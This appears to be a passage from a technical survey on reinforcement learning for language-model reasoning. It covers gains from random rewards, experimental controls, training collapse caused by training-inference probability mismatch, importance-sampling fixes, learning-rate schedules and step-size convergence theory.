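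Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several reinforcement learning papers, including the one on random rewards, with official or standardised results. They argue that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat prompting with a few examples, which requires no training. By that standard, the gain from random rewards isn't evidence of better reasoning.

Low starting scores don't fully explain the gains, though. Llama models didn't improve in the same setup, and a poor prompt for the base model doesn't explain why training on random rewards would move it toward better answers rather than worse ones.

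### Entropy and model strength

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) offer a third account in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, disputing both clipping and contamination as explanations. They proved an upper bound on how much the upper clipping limit changes the training objective on average. The bound gets smaller as the step size or the share of tokens that hit the limit gets smaller. In their runs, that share was at most 0.2%, and they conclude that clipping provides no meaningful learning signal.

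The bound by Chen and colleagues makes clipping a less likely explanation but doesn't exclude it, because a small effect can add up if it always points the same way. Random pushes partly cancel, so their total grows with the square root of the number of updates, while the total of a steady push grows in proportion to that number. A steady push one fiftieth as large as a typical random push would match the random total after 2,500 updates. Shao and colleagues trained for 300 steps of eight updates each, or 2,400 updates.

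Chen and colleagues find that clipping lowers entropy under random rewards. The covariance formula from Cui and colleagues predicts no change, because random advantages are unrelated to the probabilities, but it leaves out clipping and higher-order effects. Training that only made the model more certain didn't reliably improve accuracy.

Chen and colleagues instead point to the model's strength. An accurate model gives fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance, so random rewards should do less damage. The variation in the total advantage of the right answers supports part of this. In a group of 16 answers with random rewards, that total is zero on average, and its standard deviation is about 2.1 if 8 answers are right but only 1 if 15 are right. Training is therefore less risky for a model that's nearly always right. But the standard deviation is also 1 if only one answer is right,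 and the lower risk doesn't explain why accuracy would rise, because the average is zero in every case.

Chen and colleagues also report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models. The models they tested, across all families, had 7 to 32 billion weights. If these gains are real, the effect isn't specific to Qwen2.5-Math. The results conflict with those of Shao and colleagues and Wu and colleagues, who found no lasting benefit for the Llama models they tried. The difference might arise because some of Chen and colleagues' models had learned from a stronger model's answers. Chen and colleagues mostly measured accuracy on MATH500, so their results don't fully remove the worry about contamination. They also describe work by Oertell and colleagues (2025), who found that random rewards don't consistently improve reasoning and attribute the reported gains to details of the algorithm and the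 evaluation.

### Two models, the same answers and the same coin tosses

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, varied the model being trained separately from the answers it was trained on. They used two publicly released checkpoints from OLMo-2-7B's pretraining. The earlier one came from the end of the main pretraining phase. The later one had trained on 5 billion more tokens, from a more carefully chosen mixture that included task-focused data.

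The experiment had four steps:

1. Each checkpoint wrote a set of answers to maths problems.
2. A random process assigned rewards to the answers.
3. Both checkpoints trained on both sets for 500 updates, with the same answers, the same rewards and LoRA adapters that started out identical.
4. Mao and colleagues repeated this 16 times and tested the results on newly generated arithmetic problems.

| Answers written by | Checkpoint trained | Accuracy before | Best of 16 runs | Average gain | Average gain of the other 15 |
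|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5 | 9.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5 | 80.0 | 4.5 | 0.4 |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5 | 14.0 | 2.9 | 2.3 |
| Later | Later | 13.5 | 57.0 | 13.7 | 11.7 |

*Accuracy in percent and gains in percentage points. The last column follows from the others.*

The later checkpoint gained more from both sets of answers. Both checkpoints were trained on the same answers with the same rewards, so the quality of the answers can't explain the difference, and something about the weights must matter. The test problems were new, so memorised test answers can't explain the gains.

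Luck can strongly affect these averages. When the later checkpoint trained on the earlier one's answers, one run rose by 66.5 points, while the other 15 gained only about 0.4 points on average. Without that run, the two checkpoints would look almost the same in the top half of the table. The difference between them is more convincing when they trained on the later checkpoint's answers, because the gain doesn't depend on one run. But only the later checkpoint was then training on its own answers.

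A low starting score also biases the average change upward. A checkpoint that starts at 13.5% can lose at most 13.5 points but can gain up to 86.5, so random drift could produce a positive average gain if a few runs happen to pick up a useful habit. This explanation fits OLMo-2 better than Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which started near 50% and could lose almost as many points as it could gain.

### Training on questions that aren't questions

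Mao and colleagues then replaced each question in the training prompts with random tokens and trained an OLMo-2 checkpoint from later in the same phase on random rewards. In one version, the prompt kept its instruction to solve a maths problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a marked line. In the other, the whole prompt was random tokens. They did 32 runs of each version.

The checkpoint started at 20.5% on real test problems. The best run with the instruction reached 68.5%, while every recorded score without it was between 14.5% and 23%. Mao and colleagues report the same pattern in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

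None of these training prompts had a right answer, so the model couldn't have been rewarded for solving one. The instruction made it write in the style of a maths solution, and some sequences of random updates then made that style more usable on real problems. This resembles Shao and colleagues' account of code reasoning, in which training strengthens a way of answering that the model already has. With random tokens alone, nothing in the prompt led the model to write anything like a solution, so there was no such behaviour to strengthen.

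Mao and colleagues propose using random rewards to test a model's *reachability*, meaning how far a given amount of training can improve it. Two OLMo checkpoints that both started at 3.5% accuracy reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs with correct rewards, so current accuracy is a poor guide to what training can achieve. They describe three stages in OLMo-2's development. Early checkpoints barely improve even with correct rewards, later ones improve with correct rewards but only slightly with random ones, and checkpoints from the final phase sometimes improve a lot with random ones.

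Their formal definition of reachability averages over the randomness of training, but many of their headline figures come from the best run. A random reward contains no information about right answers, whereas picking the best of 32 runs by test score uses that information. The average gain is therefore the fairer measure of what random rewards achieve by themselves.

### Controls for claims about training

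No single explanation covers all of these results, and several could apply to the same run. Experiments meant to show how policy gradients work therefore need controls that distinguish between these explanations.

A run with random rewards is the most direct control. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends such baselines, along with tests on different model families. Correct rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH500 score by 29.1 points, only 7.7 more than random rewards did, so most of that gain isn't evidence that the model learned from right answers. In Shao and colleagues' tests, training this model on a single example raised its score by 26.0 points, only 4.6 more than random rewards. Single-example training often failed to help models from other families.

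Testing several sizes of Qwen2.5 can't replace testing other model families, because the Qwen2.5 models share much of their pretraining data and probably many behaviors. A useful comparison would include a model like OLMo-2, whose public training data lets researchers trace where a behavior came from.

Clean tests need to resemble the original benchmark as closely as possible. If a gain appears on AIME 2024 but not on AIME 2025, it is reasonable to suspect contamination. If the gain disappears on arithmetic with ten-digit answers, the change of task could also be responsible. Comparing the trained model with the base model under its best simple prompt would exclude gains that come only from learning the template.

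Repeated runs matter more than usual when the effect can depend on luck. If one run in 16 makes a large jump, an experiment with three seeds has only an 18% chance of including one, and a 95% chance would take 47 seeds. Showing every run, as Mao and colleagues do, is more informative than showing only the best or the average. When an experiment removes part of the algorithm, such as clipping, the number and size of the updates should stay the same.

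These controls would also be useful for testing other findings about training, many of which come from the same models. Jin and colleagues ran most of their entropy experiments on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and Wei and colleagues tested their extrapolation method with three Qwen models on MATH. Repeating these runs with random rewards would show which effects require an informative reward. For example, if weights follow straight paths because the average gradient keeps pointing the same way, the paths should become much less straight when the reward is random.

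## Training runs that suddenly collapse

Even with correct rewards, a policy gradient run can improve for hundreds of steps and then lose most of its gains, often within a few dozen steps. This collapse differs from the slow stalls that follow lost coverage, in which reward only stops rising.

In a typical case, described in *Beyond Precision* (2026), Zhang, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 13,000 maths problems with REINFORCE leave-one-out. Validation accuracy rose until about step 300 and then dropped sharply, while the gradient norm (the length of the estimated gradient) kept growing. The true gradient should shrink as a model learns its training problems, so a growing norm suggests that noise or error makes up more and more of the update. Meituan's LongCat team reports a similar pattern in *LongCat-Next* (2026), where reward declined and the gradient norm surged along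 with entropy, which usually falls during training.

In both projects, the software that generates answers and the software that computes gradients also assigned increasingly different probabilities to the same tokens. Researchers call this the *training-inference mismatch*, and it has become the leading explanation for sudden collapse.

### Why the same weights give different probabilities

Software designed for fast generation, such as the widely used vLLM, produces an answer one token at a time, whereas training software processes the finished answer in parallel. Both perform the same calculation mathematically, but they add the numbers in different orders, and the computer rounds every intermediate result, so their results can differ slightly.

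The order in which numbers are added in bf16 can change their sum. Neighbouring bf16 values just above 256 are 2 apart, so adding 1 to 256 gives 256 again, and so does adding another 1. Adding the two 1s first and then 256 gives 258. Real software keeps important sums in higher precision, which makes such errors smaller but doesn't remove them. The order of addition can depend on how many answers the software is processing at once.

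The resulting differences are usually tiny but occasionally large. In an example from *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026), Qwen3-8B had begun a solution with "The problem states". The generation software gave the highest probability to "that" as the next token, while the training software gave a probability of 56% to a colon and a line break. In a run with Qwen3-1.7B, the average difference in log-probability stayed small, but the largest difference in a batch could reach about 1, which is a factor of 2.7 in probability.

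### How the mismatch biases the gradient

Let $\mu$ be the policy that the generation software samples from and $\pi$ the policy that the training software computes. REINFORCE needs answers from $\pi$ but gets them from $\mu$. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning*, derive the resulting error. Written with the advantage $A$ in place of the raw reward, it is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[A\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[A\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\big(e^{-\Delta_y}-1\big)\,A\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y)\Big]$$

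$$\Delta_y=\sum_t\big(\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log\mu(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\big)$$

The factor $e^{-\Delta_y}$ is $\mu(y)/\pi(y)$. If the generation software gives an answer twice the probability that the training software does, the answer counts double.

Small errors in the tokens' log probabilities matter most when they share a sign. Over 10,000 tokens, errors of 0.0001 with the same sign add up to 1, which makes the answer's weight too large or too small by a factor of 2.7. With random signs, they would typically add up to only 0.01.

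The mismatch also breaks the argument for baselines. Subtracting a constant from the reward is harmless when answers are sampled from $\pi$, because the average of $\nabla\log\pi$ under $\pi$ is zero. Under the generation software's policy $\mu$, the average is generally not zero. For a lookup-table policy, its component for token $a$ is $\mu_a-\pi_a$. This pushes $\pi$ toward $\mu$ in contexts that usually lead to above-average answers, and away from $\mu$ in contexts that usually lead to bad ones. Each update changes the weights that both programs use, so if the rounding error keeps its sign, the gap remains and the push repeats. The zero-mismatch paper describes a method by Marek and Ryabinin (2026) that removes this drift by subtracting the average gradient under $\mu$.

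The gradient error can grow with answer length. Zhang and colleagues proved that, for rewards of 0 or 1, the error is at most $2B\,\delta\,T^2$, where $T$ is the number of tokens, $B$ is an upper bound on the norm of one token's log-probability gradient, and $\delta$ is the largest gap between the two next-token distributions in any context. One factor of $T$ comes from summing over tokens, and the other arises because an early difference between the distributions affects the context of every later token.

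The gradient error cannot exceed $2BT$ whatever the value of $\delta$, so the bound is informative only when $\delta T$ is below 1. Because the worst context determines $\delta$, a single token with probability 0.4 in one program and 0.01 in the other makes the bound uninformative for any answer longer than two tokens.

### Runs without the mismatch

The zero-mismatch paper tests the explanation by removing the difference in probabilities between the generation and training software. Its generation software, VeXact, uses the same model code as the training software and adds numbers in a fixed order whatever the batch size. The two programs therefore give bit-for-bit identical probabilities. VeXact is slower than ordinary generation software, so the paper presents it as a diagnostic tool.

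The clearest test used REINFORCE to train Qwen3-30B-A3B, with one gradient step per batch and no clipping or probability ratios. Qwen3-30B-A3B is a *mixture-of-experts* model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. One run generated its answers with vLLM and the other with VeXact.

| Run | Training reward | Validation reward, AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, before the decline at step 280 | 0.574 | 0.293 |
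| vLLM, after the decline | 0.255 | 0.067 |
| VeXact | 0.753 | 0.534 |

The VeXact run kept improving and had a much steadier gradient norm. Qwen3-1.7B showed the same contrast. Only the generation software differed between the runs, so this is strong evidence that the mismatch caused the decline. However, the experiments used only one random seed per model and covered only mathematics.

### Two ways to fail under GRPO

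GRPO often takes several gradient steps per batch, so its probability ratio needs the probability each token had before those steps. Under *recomputation*, the training software calculates this probability again. Under *bypass*, it uses the probability that the generation software returned. The paper compared the two on Qwen3-1.7B, with four gradient steps per batch.

| Setup | Training reward |
|---|---|
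| VeXact | Stays around 0.93 |
| vLLM with recomputation | Falls from 0.87 to about 0.40 over 650 steps, partly recovers, then drops to almost zero between steps 1,610 and 1,665 |
| vLLM with bypass | Falls to about 0.4 and stays above zero |

VeXact also stayed stable with two other random seeds.

Recomputation treats the tokens as if the training software had sampled them. Suppose a token has probability 0.30 in the generation software and 0.20 in the training software. It appears in the data 1.5 times as often as it should, but its ratio starts at 1, so nothing corrects for the excess. The resulting error shifted the loss more for tokens with negative advantages than for tokens with positive ones, which gave the updates a steady bias.

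Average KL divergence gave no early warning of this failure under recomputation. It stayed close to its value in the VeXact run for the first 700 steps, although reward was already falling. One reason is that it compared the training software's new probabilities with the same software's old ones, so it did not include the mismatch. Averaging also hides rare outliers. The paper's second estimator, $\rho-1-\log\rho$, gives 0.72 for a token whose ratio $\rho$ is 2.7, which adds only 0.00007 to an average over 10,000 tokens. Under bypass, where the ratio does include the mismatch, the KL estimates rose noticeably.

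Bypass uses the right old probability, but the gradient still comes from the training software. An update can therefore raise a token's probability in the training software without raising it in the software that writes the answers. To test this, the researchers recalculated the probabilities of past tokens after each of the first ten updates on GSM8K. With vLLM, 17.3% of the tokens moved against their advantage, becoming less likely after a reward or more likely after a penalty, compared with none with VeXact.

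The 17.3% is hard to interpret without the sizes of the changes. One small update barely alters most probabilities, so rounding alone could reverse the sign of many negligible changes. VeXact's figure of zero is also surprising, because tokens share weights and one token's update can outweigh another's. Weighting each token by how far it moved would show whether the reversals matter.

### Rare tokens

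Li and colleagues argue that the damage comes mainly from unlikely tokens. They assume that each logit differs between the two programs by at most a small amount $\varepsilon$. The log-probability of a token with probability $p$ then differs by at most about

$$2\varepsilon\,(1-p)$$

The limit is $0.02\varepsilon$ for a token with probability 0.99 and $1.8\varepsilon$ for one with probability 0.1.

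Sampling also favors tokens whose probability the generation software overestimates. Suppose the software's logit for a rare token is equally likely to be 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low. The software picks the token about 22% more often when the logit is too high than when it is too low, so among the rare tokens that appear in answers, the average error is an overestimate of about 0.01. Averaged over all sampled tokens, the overestimate in log-probability is the KL divergence between the two policies, which is never negative.

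Their remedy removes every token whose probability in either program is less than $e^{-13}$, or about 2.3 millionths, of the most likely token's. They tested it on Qwen3-14B-Base with answers of up to 16,384 tokens. Without correction, the divergence between the two programs grew rapidly early on and training collapsed. The run with pruning stayed stable. Pruning combined with an importance-sampling correction scored 26.55% higher on AIME 2025 than the uncorrected run at its peak.

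The results support pruning more than they support the theory behind it. The bound is almost the same for a token with a probability of 0.1 as for one with a probability of one in a million, so it doesn't explain why removing only extremely rare tokens should help. Pruning also stops the model from writing occasional nonsense tokens, which could steady training even if the two programs agreed. Testing pruning with VeXact would separate these effects.

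*LongCat-Next* describes a different kind of rare token, one that is rare only in the training software. In its collapsing runs, a single token could have a probability above 0.4 in the generation software and about 0.01 in the training software, while the probabilities of the other tokens in the answer differed by around 0.001. The logits would have to be off by about 2 to produce this gap, far more than the small errors in Li and colleagues' theory. In mixture-of-experts models, one possible cause is that the two programs send a token to different sub-networks.

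### Importance-sampling corrections

The standard correction multiplies each term in the gradient by $w=\pi/\mu$, which gives less weight to what the generation software over-sampled and more to what it under-sampled. Using the ratio for a whole answer removes the bias exactly, but can give a few answers enormous weights. *Truncated* importance sampling caps the weights at a limit, and *masked* importance sampling drops the terms whose weights exceed it, but both bring back some bias. Applying the weights token by token keeps them moderate but ignores the effect of earlier tokens on the context.

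| Experiment | Truncated, token by token | Masked |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, Qwen3-4B-Base | Prevented collapse | Didn't prevent collapse |
| Li and colleagues, Qwen3-14B-Base | Mismatch persisted | Gave the best result when combined with pruning |
| *LongCat-Next* | Delayed the entropy explosion | Delayed the entropy explosion |

The anomalous token from *LongCat-Next* suggests why these methods can fail. Its weight is $0.01/0.4=0.025$, so an upper limit on weights doesn't affect it. Token-level weighting nearly removes the token but leaves the text after it at roughly full weight, even though the training software would seldom have produced the token that led to that text. Some methods use an answer's average ratio, but in an answer of 1,000 tokens this outlier changes the average log ratio by only 0.004. *LongCat-Next* therefore filters on the absolute difference between each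 token's two probabilities.

Li and colleagues report a limit of 0.2 for both methods, which makes their results hard to compare with the others. Taken literally, that limit would cut the weight of nearly every ordinary token to a fifth, or drop the token. Zhang and colleagues used a limit of 2.

The zero-mismatch paper also tested corrections in its Qwen3-1.7B setup. The best ones, which truncated token weights at 2 and discarded any answer whose total mismatch exceeded a threshold, closely followed the VeXact run. Discarding answers without truncation worked less well. A good correction can therefore nearly replace exact agreement, but the thresholds are hard to choose without a mismatch-free run for comparison.

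### Lowering the learning rate

Zhang and colleagues think the mismatch grows with the optimisation itself. In their runs, it increased together with gradient noise, and lowering the learning rate from 0.000001 to 0.0000001 suppressed it without any change to the software. They suspect that training moves the weights into regions of high curvature, where the same rounding errors have larger effects, but they didn't measure curvature.

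They justify smaller steps with a standard inequality. If $g$ is the true gradient, $b$ the bias in its estimate, $V$ the variance of the noise and $L$ a limit on curvature, then a step with learning rate $\eta$ changes expected reward by at least

$$\eta\Big(1-\frac{L\eta}{2}\Big)\|g\|^2+\eta\,(1-L\eta)\,\langle g,b\rangle-\frac{L\eta^2}{2}\big(V+\|b\|^2\big)$$

When $\eta$ is small, dividing it by ten makes the first two terms about ten times smaller and the last one a hundred times smaller. The harm from noise therefore shrinks faster than progress does, but the harm from bias, the middle term, shrinks only as fast as progress. If the bias points against the true gradient and is larger in magnitude, a lower learning rate only slows the damage.

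A low learning rate might also only postpone the collapse. At a tenth of the original rate, a run needs about 3,000 steps to cover the distance the original run covered in 300. Zhang and colleagues reply that the slower run surged suddenly around step 1,500 while the original changed more evenly, so it wasn't simply a slower version of the same run.

Starting with a low learning rate wastes the stable early phase of training, so one proposed schedule lowers the rate partway through. It halves the rate at regular intervals until it reaches a tenth of its initial value. The warning sign is a jump in average answer length, which rose from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000 well before the collapse.

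| Model | Length jump | Halving intervals that worked | Interval that was too long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Step 110 | 125 and 204 steps | 250 steps, which only delayed the collapse |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Step 90 | 160 steps worked best | 204 steps, which led to falling AIME 2024 accuracy |

The recommended interval is 1.8 times the step at which the length jumps. This factor comes from trying three intervals on each of two related models with the same training data, so other models may need a different one. The number of passes over the data was a poor guide to when the collapse would happen. With a quarter of the data, and so four times as many passes by any given step, the collapse came later.

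The schedule stabilised runs with and without importance sampling. It also stabilised a run in fp16, a 16-bit format with more digits of precision than bf16. Qi and colleagues (2025) had found that fp16 makes training more stable, but here the fp16 run collapsed without the schedule.

### Whether the two accounts conflict

Removing the mismatch was enough to prevent collapse in the VeXact experiments, while Zhang and colleagues prevented it in theirs by lowering the learning rate, without changing the software. These results are compatible if collapse in such runs requires both a mismatch and steps large enough to amplify it.

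The mismatch and the large steps could then form a loop. Longer answers and changing weights increase the mismatch, which makes the gradient less accurate, and large steps along an inaccurate gradient move the weights somewhere worse. Removing either the mismatch or the large steps would break the loop. The steady gradient norm in the VeXact runs suggests that some of the growing noise results from the mismatch rather than starting it.

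The accounts differ on what would happen without any mismatch. If the optimisation itself is unstable, a VeXact run should also collapse at a high enough learning rate, perhaps after the same jump in answer length. If rounding is the root cause, a VeXact run should remain stable at a much higher learning rate than a vLLM run. Training one model with both programs at several learning rates would help distinguish these explanations. So far the evidence comes from separate projects that used different models and algorithms.

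### The Gradient Gap

Suk and Duan (2025), in *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR*, analyse how large a step can safely be when there is no mismatch. For one prompt with a right-or-wrong reward, they define the *Gradient Gap* as $g^+-g^-$, where $g^+$ is the average log-probability gradient of the model's right answers and $g^-$ that of its wrong ones. As in Bay and Yearick's formula without the division, the policy gradient is this difference times $J(1-J)$, where $J$ is the success rate. The gap keeps the direction of improvement and leaves out that factor. A step of length $\eta$ in the unit direction $w$ has the *gap alignment* $\Delta\mu=w\cdot(g^+-g^-)$. If the logits are linear in the weights, the log-odds of a right answer change by

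$$\log\frac{J_{\text{new}}}{1-J_{\text{new}}}-\log\frac{J}{1-J}\approx\eta\,\Delta\mu+\frac{\eta^2}{2}\big(\mathrm{Var}^+-\mathrm{Var}^-\big)$$

Here $\mathrm{Var}^+$ and $\mathrm{Var}^-$ measure how unevenly the step affects the right answers and the wrong ones. Suk and Duan expect wrong answers to vary more than right ones in language models, which would make the second term negative. A large enough step can then reduce accuracy even though its direction is good.

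For example, suppose a step of size 1 leaves the logits of right answers unchanged, lowers those of most wrong answers by 0.2, and raises those of the remaining few by 1. If those few hold a tenth of the wrong answers' total probability, the average change for wrong answers, weighted by probability, is −0.08. This is below the zero change for right answers, so the alignment is positive.

| Step size | Change in the odds of a wrong answer |
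|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.7% |
| 1 | +0.9% |
| 2 | +34% |

A sudden collapse requires shared weights or an inaccurate gradient. When the policy is a lookup table trained with exact gradients, each update raises the logit of every right answer and lowers the logit of every wrong one, whatever the step size.

Suk and Duan prove that learning makes progress if the step size satisfies $\eta\le\Delta\mu/\big(2(L+8G^2)\big)$, where $G$ bounds the length of an answer's log-probability gradient and $L$ bounds how fast that gradient changes with the weights. They also construct a problem in which a constant step of at least $60\,\Delta\mu/(L+G^2)$ drives the success rate steadily to zero. This step is 540 to 960 times larger than the one they prove safe, so the threshold they call sharp is sharp only in how it scales. Because they show the collapse in a constructed problem, a model trained with a step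 above the limit won't necessarily fail.

### Answer length and success rate

A token-by-token version of the theory adds the typical answer length $T$. When gradients change slowly compared with their size, the safe step is roughly proportional to

$$\frac{\Delta\mu\,(1-J)}{T}$$

Tripling the answer length therefore cuts the safe step to a third, even if the two programs agree perfectly. This is another reason the length jump that Zhang and colleagues observed might precede a collapse. A biased gradient would also reduce $\Delta\mu$, and with it the safe step.

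GRPO divides by answer length, which matches the factor of $1/T$. Dr. GRPO, a variant that omits this division and the division by the standard deviation, takes steps that become too large as answers get longer. The success rate has the opposite effect. The table shows each method's step as a multiple of the safe step, scaled to 1 at a success rate of 50%.

| Success rate | GRPO | Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|
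| 10% | 0.33 | 0.2 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 3 | 1.8 |
| 99% | 9.9 | 2.0 |

Suk and Duan suggest that training accuracy can level off below 100% because GRPO's steps are too large at high success rates. This part of the theory is weaker, because the factor $1-J$ appears only in the condition that guarantees progress. Their example of collapse confirms the dependence on length but not on success rate. The calculation also uses exact averages, whereas in practice, with groups of eight and a success rate of 99%, most groups contain only correct answers and produce no update.

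Suk and Duan trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on GSM8K, DeepScaleR and DAPO-17k, estimated the alignment at each step, and plotted its running total against accuracy. All three runs gave roughly the S-shaped curve that the theory predicts. But the running total can only grow, so any run with steadily rising accuracy would give a rising curve. The agreement mostly supports the first-order approximation and doesn't test the threshold. Testing that would require training the same model with step sizes above and below the threshold, at several answer lengths, to see which runs collapse.

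### Convergence at any learning rate

*REINFORCE Converges to Optimal Policies with Any Learning Rate* (Robertson, Chu et al., 2025) appears to contradict all this. It proves that REINFORCE reaches an optimal policy with any constant learning rate in problems with a limited number of steps. *Small steps no more* (2025) had covered problems with a single choice among several actions, and it cites experiments in which softmax policies learned with a learning rate of 16,384. Standard proofs need small updates so that each one improves the average reward. The newer proof instead shows that REINFORCE never permanently stops trying any action, so it eventually corrects its mistakes.

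The two theorems differ in several assumptions:

- **Parameters.** The any-rate results rest on a separate logit for each action, whereas Suk and Duan allow answers to share weights. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) extends the single-choice result to actions that share features, but only under extra conditions on the features and rewards.
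- **Step size.** A constant learning rate in REINFORCE multiplies the raw gradient, which shrinks as the success rate approaches zero. The collapsing example keeps the length of the step constant. Adam, which rescales small gradients, is closer to the second case.
- **Time.** Robertson and colleagues describe the eventual outcome. Reward can fall for a very long time before it recovers.

Suppose two answers start out equally likely and earn rewards of 1 and 0.5, and REINFORCE samples one answer per step with a learning rate of 20 and no baseline. If it samples the worse answer first, the better one's probability drops to about 0.00005, and every further sample of the worse answer lowers it a little more. REINFORCE is certain to sample the better answer eventually, but there is an even chance that this takes more than a billion steps.

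The theorem also assumes that the algorithm differentiates the same policy that generates the actions. In most language-model training, the program that generates text and the program that calculates gradients compute slightly different policies, so the guarantee wouldn't apply even to a model with a separate logit for every token in every context.
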